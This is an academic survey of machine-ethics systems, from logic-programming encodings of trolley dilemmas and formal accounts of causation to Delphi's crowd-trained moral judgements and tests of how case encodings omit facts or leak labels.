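Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, criticise an earlier program by Pereira and Saptawijaya that marked the killing as intentional in the push case and unintentional in the switch case. This encoding gives the program a moral judgement it should work out itself, and each new case needs new statements. Berreby et al. wanted to take such judgements out of the description of the case.

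Their own program starts from a description without moral terms. They wrote it in the event calculus, a logic for stating how events change what is true over time, and ran it with answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules. The tracks consist of numbered sections. Five people stand on section 4 of the main track, one on section 3 of the side track and one on the bridge. The train starts at section 0 and moves one section at each step until it hits somebody. A crash ends the lives of the people hit and stops the train.

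A second layer adds ethical rules, which classify an event as undesirable if its direct effect violates a right, such as the right to life. An action is impermissible if it leads to an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event or brings about a desirable one.

If the agent throws the switch, the train runs along the side track and hits the one person at step 4. The program records that the switch prevented the crash with the five, so the fatal crash on the side track played no part in saving them. If the agent pushes the man from the bridge onto section 2, the train hits him and stops, and that crash prevents the later one with the five. The program therefore rejects pushing the man and selects throwing the switch. When the researchers swap the numbers of people on the two tracks, the program also rejects throwing the switch, because more people would die.

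The moral layer contains nothing specific to trolleys, so a designer can reuse it for other stories. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, the same three researchers extend the approach to various ethical theories.

But the problem of closeness returns, less visibly, in how the program divides events. It treats a crash as one event that both kills the man and stops the train. Suppose a designer split the crash into a collision, which stops the train and injures the man, and a later event in which he dies of the injury. No single event would then both save the five and directly end a life, so the push would no longer violate the rule. The choice of how finely to divide events can therefore decide a moral question, even in a description without moral terms.

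Berreby and colleagues also merge conditions 2 and 4 because they hold that using an event as a means amounts to intending it, so they do not have to list intentions. Suppose Jill diverts the trolley because she hates Jack and wants him dead. In HERA, a designer can add J to her intentions, and the act then fails condition 2. The 2015 program cannot represent her motive, so it gives the same verdict as it would for a reluctant rescuer.

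### Harms that would have happened anyway

One of HERA's own examples shows a well-known weakness of the but-for test. An overloaded boat with four people aboard is sinking. All four will drown unless the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, which would kill him but save the other three. Since he dies either way, throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, and HERA permits it.

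That verdict may well be acceptable, since the man loses little and three people live. The reasoning is harder to accept, because by the same test someone who shoots a man on a sinking ship has not caused his death.

Berreby and colleagues discuss a milder example from the philosophical literature. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, while Billy stands by with a second rock, ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without Suzy, but she plainly broke it. Their program correctly identifies her throw as the cause because it traces what the throw actually led to, not what Billy would have done.

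Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) argue in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* that weak accounts of causation have limited the whole field. They identify two common shortcuts. One is to write Jack's death into the model as a direct effect of Jill pulling the lever, which makes pulling it equivalent to shooting him. The other is to compare the world before and after the action and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shot Jack just before Jill diverted the trolley, this method would blame her for his death. They recommend encoding only what the lever does to the trolley and having the program trace the effects that follow.

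Their main examples involve several sufficient causes. A village draws its water from a polluted lake through a treatment plant that can handle pollution only up to a certain level. A speaker factory discharges enough waste to reach that level, and a few hours later a medicine factory discharges the same amount. Either discharge alone would have cut off the village's water, so neither passes the but-for test, and by that test nobody is responsible.

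Sarmiento and colleagues instead formalise a test by the legal scholar Richard Wright, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that together were sufficient for the result. When the speaker factory discharges first, its waste takes effect before the other factory's, so it is the cause. When both discharge at once, both are causes. They also proved that their logic program computes exactly the causes their definition picks out. Any disagreement with the program's results is therefore about the definition and not about a bug, though the proof does not show that the definition is right about causation.

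### Beliefs and obligations

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a richer language, a modal logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. They don't use ordinary logic because it lets us replace any name with another name for the same thing, which can cause contradictions when we reason about what someone knows or intends. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, we could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and prove that the detective knows that Moe is the killer.

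Their version of the doctrine resembles HERA's but adds the condition that the agent would rather not have been in the situation at all. They left this condition out of the program because it requires reasoning about what the agent would have preferred, which is hard to compute.

The program also uses a different test for whether harm to Jack is a means. It deletes every statement that mentions Jack and checks whether the five still survive. (The printed formula, taken literally, keeps those statements and deletes the others, but the explanation beside it is clear.) A diverted trolley misses the five even without Jack, so the harm to him is not a means. In the push case, the harm is a means because nothing blocks the trolley without him. The program encoded each story in fewer than 40 statements, and the two stories differed only on this condition.

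Removing the whole person avoids the problem of closeness, since it no longer matters whether Jack's death or his body stops the trolley. But it can also misclassify a side effect as a means. Suppose Jill asks Jack to pull the lever, and he strains his back doing it. Without Jack, nobody would have pulled the lever and the five would have died, so the program would count his injury as a means of saving them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and give a similar example, in which a bat breaks a window.

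| | How the system decides that a harm is a means | Where intentions come from | Order of events | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikhail's act trees | The harm lies on the path to the goal | A reader infers them from the story | Yes | Yes |
| HERA | The good result would not have happened without it | The designer lists them | No | About values only |
| Berreby and colleagues, 2015 | It prevents a bad event or causes a good one | The program treats means as intended | Yes | No |
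| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | The good result disappears along with the people harmed | The program derives them from obligations | Yes | Yes |

Cases like Ned's are awkward for all of these systems because the man's body slows the train, yet most people accept the act. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect, which allows a harm to serve as a means if the agent does not intend it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their framework also covers this doctrine. In their simulation, however, the push case already passes the condition that the agent intends no harm, and fails only the condition about means. Dropping the condition about means to permit Ned's act would therefore permit Frank's as well, unless someone encoded that Frank intends the collision and Ned does not.

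### Sacrificing oneself

Suppose Jack is not on the bridge, and Jill jumps in front of the trolley herself. Her body stops it, so the harm to her is a means. The doctrine therefore makes her act impermissible, although most people would call it heroic.

*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes an amended doctrine that handles this by adding an exception to the condition about means for cases where the agent knows that the bad effects fall only on itself. Under the amended doctrine, Jill is allowed to jump but still not allowed to push Jack.

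The word "itself" requires the logic to distinguish between an agent knowing that a plan will harm a particular individual and knowing that it is that individual. A rescue robot might know that a plan will crush unit 7 and nobody else, but not know that it is unit 7 because it has lost track of its own number. If it carries out the plan, it is not choosing to sacrifice itself. The simplified calculus for which Govindarajulu and colleagues sketch a proof method does not yet make this distinction. They cite an earlier paper in which they formalised the amended doctrine in full.

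Under the amended doctrine, the judgment of an act also depends on what the agent believes about its benefits. If Jill jumps because she mistakenly believes she is heavy enough to stop the trolley, her mistake does not count against her. This fits Cushman's finding that people judging wrongness give far more weight to an agent's beliefs than to the outcome.

Even with this exception, a separate condition forbids the agent to intend any bad effect. Jill meets that condition only if she can block the trolley with her body without intending to be hit. If we intend our means, as Berreby and colleagues hold, she can't. The exception is also unclear about whether *all* the bad effects must fall on the agent or only those that serve as means. If all of them must, the grief of Jill's daughter would be enough to forbid the jump, unless the person encoding the story forgot to mention the daughter.

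### What someone has to supply

A proof in any of these systems guarantees only that the verdict follows from the encoding. Someone has to supply the encoding's values, intentions and causal links, and the proof cannot show that they fit the case.

HERA can learn some of the values. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that can either bake a cake or kill three people and does not know whether each is good or bad. It starts with four models, one for each combination of good and bad, each with a probability of 25%. It then sees somebody praise a cake and somebody condemn a death. After each observation, it multiplies the probability of every model that fits by 0.8 and of every other model by 0.2, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Its confidence that the doctrine permits the killing falls from 50% to 20%, and a second condemnation would bring it down to about 6%. The robot learns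 only what is good and bad in this way, and the researchers leave uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work.

Intentions are harder to observe. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two driverless cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, but nobody could tell which one that is from their behaviour in that one situation. Nobody can therefore verify a system that reveals only its actions. One could ask the system what it intends, but the check would then depend on a truthful answer. In their own simulation, the researchers avoided this difficulty by stating that the agent ought to save the people on the track, and the program derived the agent's intention from that obligation.

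The causal links usually have to be inferred from a story that seldom states them. A reader of the push case infers that the trolley would have killed the five if it had not hit Jack. Language models are far better at such inferences than MoralDM's translator was, and can draft an encoding in seconds. But the few corrections that ProEthica's user made do not establish an error rate, because they include only what one user noticed and chose to change.

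A proper measurement would compare a model's encodings, link by link, with ones that several people had written independently, and then check how often the differences changed the verdict. Small error rates could matter a lot. If a language model had a 95% chance of getting each item in a ten-item encoding right, and the errors were independent, it would get the whole encoding right only about 60% of the time. Many of the mistakes would be harmless, but the simple models of the switch and push cases differ by a single letter in one equation, and that difference determines whether Jill may act.

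## Giving the machine the case in ordinary language

For every program described so far, somebody had to turn a story into phrases, scores, events or equations. A program that reads the story itself skips that step and receives every fact the writer included. The switch case might read "Jill diverts a runaway trolley away from five people, and it kills Jack", and the push case "Jill pushes Jack in front of a runaway trolley, which kills him and saves five people". These two cases had the same description in Guarini's vocabulary, but the sentences differ, so a program that reads them can at least return different verdicts.

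The program may not respond to the right difference. Nothing in a sentence marks "pushes" as more important than "runaway", so the program has to learn from examples which words matter more.

### From words to numbers

A neural network computes only with numbers, so software first splits the text into words or parts of words and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Training on large amounts of text sets these numbers beforehand, so that words used in similar contexts get similar embeddings. For example, "kill" and "murder" get similar embeddings without anyone defining either word.

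A designer can represent a sentence by averaging the embeddings of its words. Suppose "Jill" is (1, 0), "kills" is (0, 3) and "Jack" is (2, 0). Then "Jill kills Jack" and "Jack kills Jill" both average to (1, 1). Real embeddings are much longer, but averaging them still discards the order of the words.

Contextual embeddings keep the order. The network adds information about each word's position and then recalculates every word's numbers several times, mixing in numbers from the other words. In simplified form, one round of mixing is

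new(i) = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ,

where vⱼ is what word j contributes and aᵢⱼ is how much of it goes into word i. The network calculates these shares from the words themselves, and for each word they add up to 1. So "pushes" gets one list of numbers in "Jill pushes Jack in front of a trolley" and another in "Jill pushes Jack on a swing".

The drawback of a sentence embedding is that people cannot read it. No single number in it has to stand for a motive, a consequence or anything else a person would recognise, whereas MedEthEx had one number that stood for autonomy.

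### Five representations of the same vignettes

Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020), in *Contextualized moral inference*, tested how much the choice of representation matters. They took 701 one-sentence vignettes from three collections made by psychologists. The program had to predict which kind of good or bad behaviour people saw in each vignette, such as disloyalty or unfairness. Xie and colleagues represented every vignette in five ways:

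- a contextual embedding of the whole sentence
- the average of its word embeddings
- the embedding of its main verb alone
- the average distance of its words from groups of moral terms, such as words about care or fairness
- the average emotional ratings of its words, such as how pleasant people find them

They trained four standard classifiers on each representation and tested them on held-out vignettes. The table gives the average accuracy of the four classifiers.

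| Representation | 500 vignettes, ten categories | 132 vignettes, five categories | 69 vignettes, five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual embedding | 48.2% | 57.7% | 44.6% |
| Main verb | 30.3% | 45.7% | 41.7% |
| Average of words | 12.7% | 29.3% | 34.8% |
| Distance from moral terms | 9.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| Emotional ratings | 10.5% | 21.0% | 35.9% |

The contextual embeddings performed best on all three collections. The main verb alone came second, ahead of averages that combined it with everything else. A program given only the verb could distinguish "diverts" from "pushes", but would give the same verdict on killing for money and killing in self-defence.

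The smallest collection is weak evidence. With one classifier, three very different representations all scored exactly 37.95% on it, as they would if the classifier always chose the most common category. With the same classifier, the contextual embedding led to about one more correctly classified vignette than the main verb did. On the largest collection, some averaged representations scored below the 10% expected from guessing, so something besides the representation may have lowered their scores.

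The best version misclassified "Not offering service to someone who isn't dressed up to par" as charitable, apparently because it missed the "not". It also classified a man who cheats his family out of their money as unfair when the label was disloyal, though many people would accept either answer.

### Delphi's 1.7 million judgements

Xie and colleagues had a few hundred training examples. A year later, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the University of Washington trained a system called Delphi on 1.7 million. *Can machines learn morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes the collection, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, which the researchers assembled from five existing datasets.

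| Source | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about situations from online forums, an advice column and short stories | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions, with a judgement of which is worse | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Online posts, marked for offensiveness | 28,242 |
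| ETHICS | Short, deliberately clear-cut scenarios | 20,948 |

Paid crowdworkers supplied the judgements. Where the original datasets recorded who they were, most were white, educated and American.

The researchers converted everything into questions and answers. Social Chemistry has about 292,000 rules of thumb, so each one produced about five examples on average. The table shows some of the forms, with the last input shortened.

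| Form | Input | Target output |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend | Yes, it's ok |
| Reversed statement | It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend | No, it's ok |
| Action | Change plans if there's a good reason | It's okay |
| Question | Can I change plans if there's a good reason? | It's okay |
| Action, situation and intention | Mike, who has failed a test, hits heavy bags at a gym to release his frustration | It's fine |

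They also varied the grammar, with versions such as "eating pizza" and "ate pizza", so that Delphi would learn to ignore such differences. For descriptions of actions, the target also included a class: positive, negative, or discretionary (up to the individual).

The figure of 1.7 million therefore includes many rewordings of the same judgement. Crowdworkers wrote the answer phrases for Social Chemistry, such as "it's rude", but the researchers generated phrases from the labels for ETHICS, Moral Stories and the posts.

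### Training and accuracy

Delphi started as T5, a language model from Google with 11 billion adjustable numbers. A team that included three of Delphi's makers had already trained T5 further on questions about everyday common sense, producing a model called Unicorn. Jiang and colleagues then trained Unicorn on the Norm Bank for about three days. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, write the quantity that this kind of training reduces as

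−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ),

where sₙ is a situation, jₙ is the human judgement of it, and p is the probability the model gives to that judgement. If the model gives the human answer a probability of 0.9, the example adds about 0.1 to the total. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.3. Where people disagree about a situation, the model does best by dividing the probability in the same proportions as their answers.

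The extra training in common sense made almost no difference. Variety in the examples mattered more. A smaller model reached 89.7% accuracy when trained on 1% of the data, including actions with added circumstances, but 87.1% when trained on seven times as many examples that described only the action.

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was right on 92.8% of held-out examples. This matches the average of two ratings, 91.2% for descriptions of actions and 94.3% for statements, both based on three crowdworkers' judgments of whether each answer was plausible. When Delphi had to choose among three classes, its accuracy was 80.4%. Some of the difference is harmless, since people can reasonably disagree about whether eating an apple is positive or discretionary.

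In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe a harder test using 259 situations, which they wrote by adding circumstances to simple actions. Delphi's output was negative for mowing the lawn late at night, but positive for doing so when living in the middle of nowhere. They report that whenever a circumstance changed people's judgement, Delphi's output changed in the same direction. When they also counted the size of the change, agreement was 74.5%.

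The perfect score for direction came from circumstances the researchers had thought up themselves. When Delphi went online in October 2021, the public thought of others. *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo?*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, reports that adding "if I really want to" got Delphi to approve of all sorts of crimes, including murder. According to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, Delphi's agreement with people fell from 92.1% in the lab to a little over 80% on the public's questions.

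Jiang and colleagues publish many such failures themselves. Delphi accepted practising the drums at 12:00 and 12:15 but found it rude at 12:30. It accepted genocide "if it creates jobs". It judged killing a bear wrong, but its answer changed if the bear was ugly. In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan add that Delphi classed violently mashing potatoes for one's children as immoral. Guarini could list every phrase that might mislead his network, but no such list exists for free text. Training examples can also contain wording that predicts the label but has no moral relevance.

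### Rights and customs

To test Delphi for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people. This gave 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi gave the wrong answer on 1.3% of them.

The error rate was 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. This suggests that many of the errors came from reading the sentence as a description of the world, where poor people often do lack rights on paper or in practice. But a few groups still fared worse with "should", including homeless people and North Koreans.

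The rights test covers a narrow kind of prejudice. A model's answers could support everyone's right to equal pay and still treat an ordinary act as suspicious when a member of a minority does it. Jiang and colleagues give "black people walking towards you at night" as an example of a query that Delphi got wrong. They collected 78,131 queries from the website, many about race, gender or religion, and paid crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers. They then trained a new version, Delphi+, which had an error rate of 0.7% on the rights test.

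Delphi also made errors about customs outside the United States. It classed greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, which the researchers count as correct, but as "okay" in Qatar, which they count as wrong. It also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean. A large dataset does not help with such errors if nearly everyone who labelled it comes from the same country.

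### Shooting a bear to save your child

The philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951 that one could find shared moral principles by collecting many people's judgements of particular cases. Jiang and colleagues took this as the model for Delphi. Rawls later argued that ethics must "work from both ends", with general principles and particular judgements each correcting the other. The researchers built a hybrid version of Delphi to try this.

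The hybrid gathers several judgements about a case and looks for the most consistent set. It processes one of its published examples, "shooting a bear to save your child", in four steps.

1. A parser splits the event into "shooting a bear" and "save your child". The language model GPT-3 writes paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear".
2. Delphi judges the event, the paraphrase and each part separately. Another model, COMET, infers unstated facts, for instance that the bear dies. Written rules then use these inferences to produce further judgements. The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten principles of common morality, such as "do not kill".
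3. The program links judgements that conflict, such as different verdicts on two paraphrases of the same event.
4. A solver decides which judgements to keep, and the majority among those gives the verdict.

| Judgement | Source | Class | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting a bear to save your child | Delphi | Negative | 3 |
| Defending your child by shooting a bear | Delphi | Neutral | 3 |
| Shooting a bear | Delphi | Negative | 1 |
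| Save your child | Delphi | Positive | 1 |
| Killing, first version of the rule | Rule | Negative | 1 |
| Killing, second version of the rule | Rule | Neutral | 1 |
| Overall moral tone | Rule | Neutral | 1 |
| Obeying the law | Rule | Neutral | 1 |
| Causing pain | Rule | Neutral | 1 |

The solver maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ.

Here xᵢ is 1 if the solver keeps judgement i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the judgement's weight. The second sum adds 1 for each conflicting pair unless the solver keeps both judgements.

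For a simplified calculation, suppose that the judgements on "shooting a bear" and "save your child" conflict with nothing, and that any two of the other seven conflict if their classes differ. Two of those seven are negative and five are neutral, which makes ten conflicts. The main options score as follows:

- Keeping everything scores 13 for the weights and 0 for the conflicts, a total of 13.
- Dropping the five neutral judgements scores 6 + 10 = 16.
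- Dropping the two negative judgements scores 9 + 10 = 19.

The solver selects the last option, which leaves five neutral judgements, one negative and one positive, so the verdict is neutral, as in the published example. Delphi's own verdict on the event was negative, even though it rated "killing a bear to save a child" as acceptable elsewhere.

A reader can trace this verdict to particular judgements, which is impossible with Delphi alone. But the verdict also depends heavily on the number of rules. Without the rules on law and pain, which have little to do with the dilemma, the neutral option would have won by only 13 to 12. If the researchers had then added another version of the killing rule that came out negative, the two options would have tied. They wrote several versions of each principle, and Gert's theory doesn't determine how many there should be.

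The hybrid scored 3.7 percentage points higher than Delphi on a set of morally charged queries from the website and 2 points lower on the Norm Bank, a modest gain for such a complex system. The hybrid also has no component that distinguishes means from side effects. Its parser would divide both trolley cases the same way, into something Jill does to Jack or the trolley and the saving of five people. Any difference between its verdicts would have to come from how Delphi judged the wording or from the consequences COMET inferred.

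### Describing opinions or passing judgement

Delphi's makers say that it predicts what people think. Talat and colleagues disagree, arguing that a system that outputs moral judgements creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend, because a moral judgement ranks possible acts or states of the world as better or worse. They first published this criticism as *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), within weeks of Delphi's release.

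Talat and colleagues also object to treating the crowd's answer as the right one. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be very accurate because individual errors cancel out, and anyone can check it by weighing the ox. Moral answers can't be checked by measurement, and averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that most of the crowd shares. Talat and colleagues point to discrimination against Roma people, which has majority support in parts of Europe. They add that moral views improve through argument, and that nobody can argue with Delphi. The crowdworkers don't know what view was derived from their answers, and no one person holds that combined view.

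Some of their criticisms concern the data. One of Delphi's outputs is that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad", which is sensible medical advice but not really a moral judgement. Jiang and colleagues defend including social norms along with moral ones, citing psychologists who find no clear line between the two, but this defence does not obviously cover advice about allergies.

In reply to the main charge, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has recorded moral views in many countries since 1981. They say that Delphi's outputs, like the survey's results, can be read as reports of majority opinion without endorsement, and that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority. They also reject the complaint that a system cannot learn from contradictory judgements, arguing that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards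 consistent principles.

Their own definitions make the comparison with a survey awkward. Their example of a descriptive claim is "people think abandoning babies is bad", and their example of a prescriptive one is "abandoning babies is bad". Delphi's outputs have the second form. A notice on the website can supply the missing "people think". Delphi's team added such notices, but *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) describes them as added after the launch in response to public criticism. The institute itself (AI2, 2021) advertised Delphi as "capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation a user describes".

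A survey also reports how many people gave each answer, but Delphi outputs the same "it's wrong" whether 55% or 99% of people would agree. Its training encourages it to estimate these proportions, and Jiang and colleagues used its numerical scores in another experiment, so they could have shown users something similar. Their list of future work includes outputs that show a range of opinion.

Delphi's approval of genocide that creates jobs raises a different problem. Delphi extrapolates from people's answers, and here the extrapolation is false as a description, because hardly anyone holds that view. This partly supports Jiang and colleagues, because if the aim is to describe what people think, the output is clearly an error, and asking people is enough to show it. But it means that users cannot treat an unfamiliar verdict as a report of anyone's opinion.

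The project also departs from description when it corrects for prejudice. If the crowdworkers were prejudiced against homeless people, an accurate description of their views would include that prejudice. Jiang and colleagues instead count every departure from the Universal Declaration as bias, and chose extra training data to reduce it. They acknowledge that their evaluation uses prescriptive standards. The correction is defensible, but the reason for it is that the prejudice is wrong, not that the crowdworkers lack it. In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson argues that a purely descriptive system must "get lucky with ethical inputs" to produce ethical outputs.

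Programs can also use Delphi's verdicts, which are predictions of public opinion, to choose what happens next in a story or game without anyone reading them. In one experiment, a language model wrote five possible next sentences for a story, and a program kept the one for which Delphi's positive score most exceeded its negative score. In another study, a team that included some of Delphi's makers used it to steer characters in a text-based game away from harmful acts.

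Still, Talat and colleagues go too far in saying that a model that generates moral judgements cannot avoid setting norms. Predicting that a jury will convict is different from convicting someone. Similarly, the output "about 80% of American crowdworkers would call this wrong" would be a claim about crowdworkers, and Talat and colleagues accept that data like Delphi's might help to measure a population's views. The defence that a system only predicts people's judgements works if the system names the population and gives the proportion, but it does not work well for the version of Delphi that the public used.

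### Verdicts without special training

Jiang and colleagues took their results to show that moral judgement needs to be taught explicitly. Their main evidence was a comparison with general language models, which learn to continue text of all kinds. To test GPT-3 without examples, they attached a description of each possible class to the action and chose the class whose complete sentence GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. This method was right 60.2% of the time. With 30 worked examples in its instructions, GPT-3 reached 82.8%, and the later GPT-4 reached 79.5% with no examples.

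Delphi's 13-point lead over GPT-4 is now of historical interest, and it did not measure moral knowledge alone. Delphi was trained on more than a million examples in the test's format, including its conventions about what counts as discretionary, while GPT-4's instructions included none. GPT-3 improved greatly when given 30 examples, which suggests that part of what it lacked was familiarity with the task.

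Newer results further weaken the case for special training. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 items based on ETHICS to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, with instructions but no further training. All three matched the majority verdict of human annotators on 88% to 89% of the items. Delphi was tested on different items, so these figures cannot be used to rank it against the three models. On dilemmas, where people are less sure, *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found that agreement with human votes ranged from 62% to 88%, depending on the model.

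The main practical change is that researchers now use instructions to specify much of what they once specified with labels. Delphi's designers would have needed a new set of labelled examples to make it judge blame instead of wrongness, but researchers using a general model can change the question. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) describes one common method, in which the researcher gives the model a scenario and two actions and tells it to repeat the one it would choose. The models usually chose as people did in clear cases and divided about evenly in ambiguous ones. Machidon and colleagues also asked for a rationale, which Delphi could not supply, from a fixed list that included harm and broken promises.

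This convenience makes it harder to know whose judgements the model reproduces. Delphi's makers could name the datasets and say roughly who had labelled them. A general model learns from a huge mix of text, and its developer then trains it further towards the answers the developer prefers. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared such models with a representative sample of American adults. Models from different companies gave systematically different weight to concerns such as care and loyalty, and more capable models differed more from the sample. The study suggests that the companies' further training may be responsible, but it could not establish this.

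A general model is therefore harder to compare with the World Values Survey than Delphi was, because it is not supposed to report any population's opinions. General models can also fail to reproduce how people's opinions are split. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models largely share the average preferences of people who answered the Moral Machine, but they express them almost without exception where people are divided.

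Delphi's terms of use told people not to treat its outputs as advice, but people routinely ask general models for advice. Van Nuenen (2026) notes in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that people increasingly consult these models about everyday moral and personal problems, and that the models judge each dilemma as the user presents it. The user therefore now encodes the case, usually without knowing it, and is often one of the people in the dispute.

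## Finding what an encoding leaves out or gives away

Someone who describes a quarrel to a language model chooses which facts to include, much as Guarini chose his 18 phrases. The description can leave out the fact that matters or give away the answer. A designer can check an encoding for both faults before trusting a program's verdicts.

An encoding needs both checks because it can easily pass one by failing the other. If an encoding's only feature were whether the act was permissible, no two cases that deserved different verdicts would share an encoding, but the person who filled in the feature would already have judged every case.

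### Cases that become identical

To look for missing facts, we take two cases that people judge differently, encode both and compare the results. If the encodings match, a program's verdicts must match too, and we can calculate how much this lowers its agreement with people. In Hauser and colleagues' survey, 89% of people accepted the switch case and 11% accepted the push case. A program that gives both cases the same verdict will agree with respondents half the time on average, whichever verdict it gives, while one that can distinguish the cases could reach 89%.

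| Encoding | Switch and push cases | Verdicts on the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Guarini's phrases | Identical | Always the same |
| Scores for harm and benefit | Identical | Always the same, though GenEth reports a contradiction if an ethicist wants them to differ |
| HERA's causal models | One equation differs | Different in the simple model; in the more accurate one, different only if being hit counts as bad in itself |
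| Plain text | The wording differs | Can differ, though perhaps for the wrong reason |

A designer should compare verdicts as well as encodings, because two cases can have different equations and still get the same verdict, as in HERA's row.

Text passes this check too easily, because two sentences count as different even when only the colour of the trolley changes. For a program that reads text, a better check is to change one important fact and see whether the verdict changes.

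Someone also has to think of the pairs of cases to compare. With a large collection of labelled cases, a computer can do part of this search by grouping cases with matching encodings and listing the groups whose labels conflict. A person must then read those cases, since a conflict may come from a labelling mistake or honest disagreement.

### Features that reveal the label

An encoding can also give away the answer, which is harder to notice than an omission because it makes a program look good. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) contains 12,000 short stories collected from crowdworkers. Each story has a norm, a situation and an intention, followed by a moral and an immoral action, each with its consequence. In one story, the norm is that people should keep their pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his border collie. In the moral version he walks her on the leash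 for an hour, and she flops on the floor when they get home. In the immoral version he lets her off the leash, and she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control.

Emelin and colleagues told the crowdworkers to avoid morally charged words, such as "steal", when describing the actions. They then trained RoBERTa, a language model, to classify actions as moral or immoral, and gave it more of the story in each round. They tested it on three sets of stories: one with unusual norms, one with actions that contained none of the 100 words most typical of moral or immoral actions, and one with pairs of very similarly worded actions.

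| What the classifier received | Unusual norms | No telltale words | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| Action and norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The classifier was still 98% to 99% accurate when the researchers gave it only the action and its consequence, without the norm, the situation or the intention. Crowdworkers tended to give moral actions happy consequences and immoral actions unhappy ones, so the classifier could get the label by detecting whether the story ended well. This may be why it seemed to do better when given more information.

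Emelin and colleagues remark that this pattern arose naturally and is arguably mostly true to life. Even if so, a program that relied on it would judge wrongness poorly. It would tend to excuse people like Jenny, whose attempt to do harm fails, although people think such an attempt is about as wrong whether it succeeds or fails. It would also be little use to anyone deciding what to do, because the consequence would not have happened yet.

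A designer can repeat this check on any encoding by training a classifier on each feature alone and comparing its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on all the features. High accuracy from one feature doesn't prove the encoding is faulty, since some features ought to predict the verdict. The designer has to ask whether the feature would predict it equally well in the cases the program will be given later. A happy ending, for example, would not if those cases included failed crimes and unlucky rescues.

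### Editing the stories

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, tested a similar classifier with a contrast set, a group of test cases made by slightly editing existing ones. The classifier, another version of RoBERTa, received the whole story, including the consequence. It got 99.55% of 2,000 unedited cases right. Fitzgerald then edited the first 333 cases in several ways.

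| Edit | Correct verdict | Edited cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names or genders | Unchanged | 324 | 100% |
| A misleading or irrelevant norm | Unchanged | 333 | 98.2% |
| Wording that suggests a verdict | Unchanged | 328 | 71.7% |
| A different fact | Reversed | 188 | 51.6% |

An example of suggestive wording is "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space". Direct statements like this reduced accuracy to 77%, and subtler hints reduced it to 59%. In one factual edit, a child gives her classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones.

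These edits reversed the correct answer, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored close to zero. This one scored 51.6%, which is near chance but means it responded correctly to about half of the edits. It did worst when the edit changed an object, as with the cigarettes, and got only 6 of those 23 cases right.

Fitzgerald suggests that the classifier needed norms during training but could do without them afterwards, as a person who has learned that stealing is wrong needs no reminder. Emelin and colleagues' result suggests a simpler explanation, that the classifier could ignore the norm because it could read the consequence. This would also explain some of the missed facts, wherever an edit changed the action but left the old consequence in place. Repeating the test with a classifier that is never given consequences would help decide between these explanations.

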